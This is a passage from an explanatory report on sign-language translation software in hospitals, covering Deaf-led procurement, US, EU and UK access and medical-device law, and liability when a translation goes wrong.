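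Hospitals could detect substitution early if they chose the right measure. Suppose a hospital sees 100 signing patients a month, both before and after it introduces translation software.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters booked | 80 | 50 |
| Interpreters who came | 60 | 45 |
| Share of bookings filled | 75% | 90% |
| Patients with an interpreter | 60% | 45% |

The booking figures in this invented example have improved, even though fewer patients had an interpreter. The hospital would have to ask the patients in BSL or ASL to find out whether they chose to go without one.

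### From demands to requirements

The term "Deaf-led" is vague unless a buyer defines it. Hickman and colleagues object to projects that ask Deaf people to comment only when a system is nearly finished. They propose that, before consulting Deaf representatives, a public body write down which decisions the representatives can influence or control. The representatives would have an explicit right to recommend buying no AI. Officials who rejected their advice would have to explain why.

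A hospital should be able to show from its records that Deaf advisers met before staff wrote the specification, that it paid them at professional rates, and that "no AI" was a real option. Under a stricter test, an advisory committee such as Google's would also need the power to stop a release.

Hickman and colleagues also recommend an independent oversight body with a Deaf majority, and annual performance reports in BSL from every public body that uses such a system. Smaller hospitals would struggle to find enough Deaf linguists and technical experts, so the researchers propose a national network funded by the government and the NHS. Robert Adam, who chairs the British Deaf Association, and Joseph Murray wrote the foreword, which gives the proposals more support among Deaf organisations than academic reports usually have.

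The barriers to inclusive purchasing are technical and financial as well as procedural, though the researchers describe them as only procedural. Their own proposals need money for experts and interpreters. Deaf advisers can stop a hospital from buying a translator that misses headshakes, but they cannot fix that fault. No trial has yet compared Deaf-led purchasing with the usual kind, so the argument for it rests on rights and on the reasonable expectation that signers will notice faults that hearing buyers would miss.

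The British government has not yet adopted the recommendations. In UK Parliament's *Sign Language* (2026), the minister Stephen Timms wrote on 10 November that the government was considering them. It is also helping to fund a public dialogue on AI and BSL, run by RNID and Sciencewise, which will make its own recommendations.

Organisations considering automatic interpreting can already use a set of checklists from the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology and the SAFE AI Task Force, described in MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting*. The published part covers how an organisation introduces and manages a system. According to Gallaudet University, the coalition is also planning a realistic test environment for tools meant for everyday conversation. A hospital would need both the checklists and the testing, because a well-managed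 system can still get a dose wrong.

The table lists the main demands and, in the right-hand column, suggests tests a hospital could use to check whether it meets them. No Deaf organisation has adopted these tests as a standard.

| Demand | What would not be enough | What a hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf leadership in design | One Deaf adviser who sees the finished product | Deaf people held paid, senior roles from the start and could stop the project |
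| Deaf-led testing | An average accuracy score from the supplier | Deaf testers of different ages, regions and disabilities took part, with separate results for each group |
| Disclosure | A line in the terms of use | The patient is told in sign language, and the clinician sees a label on every translated message |
| Choice of a human | A button for an interpreter who is not available | Patients who refuse the software wait no longer for care than those who accept it |
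| Control over data | One consent form for care and AI training | Patients can refuse training use, and a request to delete a recording leads to its deletion |
| A way to complain | An English web form | Patients can complain in sign language and receive an answer from a named person |

Both signers and staff need to know when software is translating. Venade's declaration concerns what signers are told, but a nurse who receives a message produced with sign-to-text software may not know that it was translated. A hospital could use its messaging system to ask senders whether they had used a translation tool, though some patients might reasonably worry that their answer would affect how staff treated them.

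The demand for choice is the hardest to verify, because patients can sign a form without having had a real alternative. Suppose a clinic offers an appointment tomorrow with translation software or one in three weeks with an interpreter. If 90% of patients choose the earlier appointment, the clinic could report that they prefer the software, even though many may only have wanted to be seen sooner. For a fair comparison, the clinic would have to offer both options on the same day.

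Patients who want to use the software should also have the right to choose it. A Deaf woman may prefer to use her own phone to ask a short question about a repeat prescription, or to avoid having an interpreter she knows present for a private conversation. Staff could respect that choice and still bring in an interpreter if the conversation became more serious, provided they told her at the start that they might.

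## Legal duties and device rules

Suppose a surgeon in an American hospital needs a deaf patient's consent to remove an ovarian cyst. The patient also has to decide what the surgeon should do if the cyst turns out to be cancer. She signs ASL and asks for an interpreter, but a nurse offers her a tablet with a sign-to-text app. The federal access rules do not mention sign language recognition, so the hospital has to apply rules written for interpreters, captions and written notes.

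### Which American rules apply

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers public and private hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers health providers that receive money from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Almost all hospitals receive this money because they treat Medicare or Medicaid patients.

The rules differ on who chooses the aid. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 36.303 Auxiliary aids and services* (2023) recommends that private hospitals consult the patient but leaves the final decision to the hospital, provided the chosen method results in effective communication. *§ 35.160 General* (2019) requires public hospitals to give "primary consideration" to what the disabled person requests. The Section 1557 rule, published in the eCFR as *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this stricter standard to every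 provider it covers, so a private hospital that takes Medicare cannot rely on the looser ADA rule for private hospitals.

Recent lawsuits have left these duties in place. A federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026). Another case challenges the rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, an older law that also binds federally funded providers. The settlement proposed in August would remove references to community integration and leave the rest of the rule unchanged, according to Pavisich's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026).

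### The consent discussion, step by step

The hospital must first consider the nature, length, complexity and context of the conversation, and how the patient normally communicates. A written note is probably enough for a visitor asking for a room number, but a patient consenting to surgery needs to ask questions, learn about the risks and compare alternatives. The Justice Department's nonbinding guidance, *ADA Requirements*, advises that a signing patient will generally need an interpreter to give a medical history or discuss a serious diagnosis and its treatment.

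The app is not a qualified interpreter under the current definitions. The ADA definition, reproduced in Corada's *Qualified interpreter*, requires someone who can interpret effectively, accurately and impartially, "both receptively and expressively". An interpreter must therefore understand the patient's signing and also convey the doctor's words to the patient. An app that only turns signing into text can, at best, do the first. The Justice Department once proposed dropping the phrase "both receptively and expressively", and Corada records that many commenters objected because the two skills are so different.

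The Section 1557 definition is stricter still. The interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency, interpret without adding, omitting or changing anything, preserve the tone and emotional level of what each person expresses, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. No court or regulator appears to have accepted software as a qualified interpreter, and both definitions refer to an interpreter who appears on site or by video, which fits a person much better than a program. A company could one day argue that a two-way system qualifies, because neither definition contains the word "human".

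The hospital might argue that the app is another kind of permitted aid, since the official list is open-ended and includes written notes, captions and accessible communication technology. However, the general wording for deaf people concerns making spoken information available to them. Live captions of the surgeon's words fit that description well, while translating the patient's signing conveys information from the patient instead. The translation could still count as a "similar" service, but the hospital would have to show that the whole arrangement, including the captions, works as well for this patient as speech does for a hearing patient.

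Under the Justice Department's guidance, a hospital subject to "primary consideration" must honour the patient's request for an interpreter unless an equally effective alternative is available, or the request would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter the service. It would be very hard to prove that the app is equally effective, because the patient may read English poorly, nobody has shown that the software handles consent discussions safely, and Google restricts its own tool to low-stakes communication.

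An undue burden is also hard to prove. The head of the organisation or a designee has to consider all the resources available and put the reasons in writing. A ward manager cannot refuse to provide an interpreter because the cost would exceed the ward's monthly budget. Even if the hospital proves an undue burden, it must still provide the most effective alternative it can.

Video remote interpreting would often be that alternative, if it meets four conditions:

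- the connection delivers live video without lags, blur or irregular pauses
- the picture is sharp and large enough to show the face, arms, hands and fingers of both signers, whatever position the patient is in
- the voices are clear
- staff have enough training to set it up quickly

The Justice Department also says in its guidance that video interpreting will not work for someone who cannot see the screen, for example because an injury prevents staff from positioning her properly. By the same reasoning, an app would also fail if its camera could not capture the patient's hands.

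The disability rules do not require the patient to accept an interpreter if she prefers the app, perhaps because the only interpreter available is a family friend. But the surgeon still needs valid consent. A surgeon who cannot tell what the patient has understood could offer a video interpreter from another region or postpone a non-urgent operation.

The hospital also cannot meet its duty by asking the patient to use her own phone. The rules require the hospital to provide aids free of charge and in good time. They also forbid it from requiring her to bring someone to interpret, though they do not mention devices.

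### What changes in an emergency

The ADA has a narrow emergency exception. Staff may rely on an adult or child who is with the patient to interpret if someone's safety or welfare is under imminent threat and no interpreter is available. The exception covers only accompanying people, not software, and the general duty to communicate effectively still applies.

That general duty depends on context, so a hospital could reasonably argue that an app was the best aid available for the first ten minutes after a patient arrived bleeding. The argument would weaken the longer the hospital went without calling an interpreter. For patients with limited English, Section 1557 usefully requires a qualified interpreter, on arrival, to confirm or supplement what the temporary helper conveyed, but the disability rules have no equivalent requirement.

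American medical law has a separate emergency doctrine that lets doctors treat a patient who cannot consent when waiting would endanger her. A conscious deaf patient who could make the decision through an interpreter does not lack capacity just because the hospital has not found one. The doctrine might still apply if waiting for an interpreter would kill her, but the details depend on state law.

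### Human review of machine translation

Section 1557 requires a qualified human translator to check machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. A consent form meets that test. However, the requirement covers only people with limited English proficiency, and the rule defines machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. Sign-to-text software takes in body movements, so it falls outside the definition.

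This section may not cover Deaf signers, although many ASL users fit the rule's definition of limited English proficiency: having a primary language other than English and a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand English. The matching definition of an interpreter requires proficiency in two spoken languages, which suggests that the drafters had hearing patients in mind. Even if a court let a signer use this section, she would still have to show that signed input fits a text-based definition.

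A hospital that uses software to translate a consent form for a deaf immigrant who reads Spanish but little English must have a human translator review the translation. No clause specifically requires a human to check the output when the hospital uses an app to translate her answers from sign language.

She still has protection, because the effective-communication duty should already give her an interpreter for a conversation that important. The missing review matters more for written exchanges outside the consultation, such as a signed message about side effects that staff receive as text. A hospital could close the gap with its own policy, such as having a qualified interpreter confirm any machine-translated message about medicines before staff act on it.

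### The clause on decision tools

Section 1557 also prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. It clearly includes software that analyzes a patient's signing to screen for dementia. Whether it includes translation software is less clear. A nurse who uses such software to arrange a follow-up visit is not making a clinical decision with it, but a doctor who orders a scan because the screen reads "severe pain on the right" arguably is.

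If the clause applies, a hospital must not discriminate through the tool on grounds including sex, age and disability. Atwell and colleagues tested two ASL models, and both misread women more often than men. A recogniser with this disparity could create a legal problem as well as a clinical one.

Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure such characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk. This duty may not cover sign recognition. A dementia screen might take the patient's age as an input, but a sign language translation tool normally receives only video or landmarks. It can work badly for older patients even if no one enters their age. The general prohibition would still apply, but a patient would need accuracy figures for her group to prove the disparity, and suppliers seldom publish them.

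### What regulators have enforced

American regulators have acted against hospitals over missing interpreters and faulty video links. In April 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced agreements in two such cases. One concerned a psychiatric hospital in Puerto Rico that had not provided an interpreter for a deaf person's court-ordered evaluation. The other concerned a deaf woman's allegations that Essentia Health West, a provider in Minnesota and North Dakota, had told her to bring an interpreter to a prenatal appointment, used faulty video interpreting during an ultrasound and provided no qualified interpreter during labour.

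Both providers agreed to record patients' communication needs for later visits, use reliable video and train their staff. HHS will monitor the first provider for two years and the second for one year. HHS (2026) had reached another agreement in February with Bayhealth, a Delaware health system, after a complaint from a deaf person.

The Justice Department enforces the ADA separately. Pacific ADA Center's *Justice Department reaches agreement with Sunrise Hospital and Medical Center* (2025) describes a settlement reached after a deaf father in Nevada was denied an interpreter. The new policies apply to 190 affiliated facilities across the country, so one complaint can change practice well beyond the hospital where it arose.

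None of these cases involved sign recognition software, but the Essentia complaint is still a warning to buyers, because having a device in the room did not prevent an investigation into whether it worked.

A hospital that adopts such software must also cover it in its written procedures. According to the preamble to the Section 1557 rule in the Federal Register, providers must train everyone who deals with patients, including temporary staff, and keep the training records for at least three years. An agency nurse would therefore need to know to use the tablet for greetings and directions and an interpreter for consent discussions.

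### When the software is a medical device

Access law governs the hospital, while device law mainly governs the maker. In the United States and the European Union, device classification depends chiefly on the maker's intended purpose, so two programs could use the same tracker and very similar neural networks, yet only one might be a medical device.

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from the product's labels, advertising, design and circumstances of sale. A disclaimer helps the maker, but it would help little if sales staff were demonstrating the product to surgeons as a tool for obtaining patients' consent.

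A dementia screen has a diagnostic purpose, so it would almost certainly be a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but only if it does not analyse medical images or certain patterns and signals, and if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A neural network that scores the path of a patient's wrists would have difficulty meeting either condition.

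General sign dictation does not diagnose or treat anything, even when it translates a conversation about an illness. However, the FDA has a device category for powered communication systems, which people use when a physical impairment prevents them from communicating in the normal way. The category covers only products intended for medical purposes, and these do not normally need FDA clearance before sale. The FDA does not appear to have decided whether a sign language translator sold to hospitals belongs in this category.

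European law is less clear about communication aids. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 includes products intended to compensate for a disability. A maker could argue that its software translates between two languages and does not compensate for a disability, and many Deaf people would agree. A regulator could answer that hearing aids are medical devices and that this software serves the same patients. The regulation's introductory text excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care, which makes a much stronger case for exempting an ordinary phone feature than a product designed for medical consultations.

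### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second classification. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into a device class that needs this assessment. Most other device software is in the lowest class, where the maker certifies its own product, so a simple communication aid could be a medical device without being high-risk AI.

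The Act also lists some high-risk uses directly, including sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients and recognising emotions from biometric data. A sign language translation system that interprets raised eyebrows as grammar does not count as emotion recognition, but an added feature that labels the patient "distressed" probably would.

The table gives the likely treatment of four products. It is an interpretation of the legal texts, since no regulator has published a decision on any of these products.

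| Maker's stated purpose | Device in the US? | Device in the EU? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sign dictation, with medical use excluded | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Translating patients' signing for doctors | Uncertain | Uncertain | Only if it needs an outside device assessment |
| Translating signing and ranking patients by urgency | Probably | Probably | Yes |
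| Screening signers for dementia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. For other systems, the main duty is transparency, which means makers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The EU AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Under the original 2024 timetable, the transparency duty and the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a buyer should check the consolidated Act for the current dates.

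### Britain

Sign-to-text on phones does not yet translate BSL, but British hospitals will face the same choice when a BSL product arrives. The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. These include providing an auxiliary aid or service, such as an interpreter, where a disabled person would otherwise be at a substantial disadvantage. The provider cannot charge the patient for it. The duty is anticipatory, so a hospital has to plan for deaf patients before any arrive.

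The Act has no equivalent of "primary consideration" and no specific emergency exception. A court would ask what was reasonable, taking account of urgency, cost and how well the adjustment worked. A hospital that had weeks to book an interpreter for planned surgery would find it very difficult to defend using an app that might drop the word "if".

The Accessible Information Standard sets out what the duty requires in practice in the NHS and publicly funded adult social care in England. Organisations must identify a patient's communication needs, record them, flag them on the record, share them where appropriate and meet them. A 2025 revision added a requirement to review them. If a patient's record specifies a BSL interpreter, a hospital that gives her a tablet instead has not met the recorded need unless she agrees to the change.

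The British Sign Language Act 2022 recognises BSL as a language of England, Wales and Scotland and requires the government to report on how its departments promote and use BSL. It gives patients no new right to an interpreter. A patient who wants to take legal action must still sue under the Equality Act, generally in the county court in England and Wales, and normally within six months.

In Britain, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose. The NHS in England has separate clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it, which can apply even when the software is not a medical device. A hospital introducing sign language translation software into patient care would need to record the hazards, such as a missed negation, and have a suitably qualified clinician oversee how the hospital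 controls them.

### Who is liable for a wrong translation

In the earlier operation example, the hospital uses the app although its maker excludes medical use. The patient wants the ovary removed only if the cyst is cancerous, but the translation leaves out that condition. The surgeon removes a healthy ovary and later learns that the cyst was benign.

The hospital and the surgeon would be the most obvious defendants. The patient could argue that she never consented to what happened, and that a careful surgeon would not have relied on a tool whose maker warned against this use. The warning alone would not make the surgeon liable, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to use products outside their stated purpose, but here an interpreter was the obvious alternative. In Britain, the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* decision of 2015 requires doctors to discuss material risks in a way the patient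 can understand, which a one-way translation cannot ensure.

Breaking the access rules is a separate wrong, but the compensation for it can be small. Under the part of the ADA that covers private hospitals, a patient who sues can get a court order but no damages. Section 1557 and Section 504 allow damages, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that they do not allow damages for emotional distress. In that case, a physiotherapy provider had refused to provide an ASL interpreter for a deaf and legally blind woman. The patient in the example has a physical injury, so she could claim for malpractice. A patient whose only harm was a frightening night in hospital, understanding nothing, might recover very little under federal law.

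The maker's position is less certain. Its exclusion of medical use is a strong defence, particularly if the hospital knew about it. But under American product liability law, liability often depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether the warning was adequate. A company that puts sign-to-text on ordinary phones can foresee its use in hospitals, and a nurse reading the screen may never have seen the maker's warning.

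The EU's new Product Liability Directive strengthens that argument. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether a product is defective, and they can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. In Britain, it is unsettled whether the equivalent law covers software supplied without a physical product.

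A European hospital can also take on some of the maker's duties. Under the AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. A hospital that formally adopted a consumer translator to triage emergency patients could fall under this rule once the high-risk duties apply. One doctor glancing at a translation on a patient's phone seems unlikely to trigger it, but the Act does not specify how much informal use would.

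Deaf people raised this problem before the phone feature existed. Shaul told the Colorado board in 2024 that people at the #DeafSafeAI webinars had asked whether there were legal frameworks to assign liability, channels for complaints and accreditation for the technology. There is still no reported judgment on an injury caused by sign language recognition. A hospital can settle part of the liability question by contract, for instance by requiring the supplier to approve clinical use in writing and to share the cost of claims. It has no such contract for an app on a patient's own phone.
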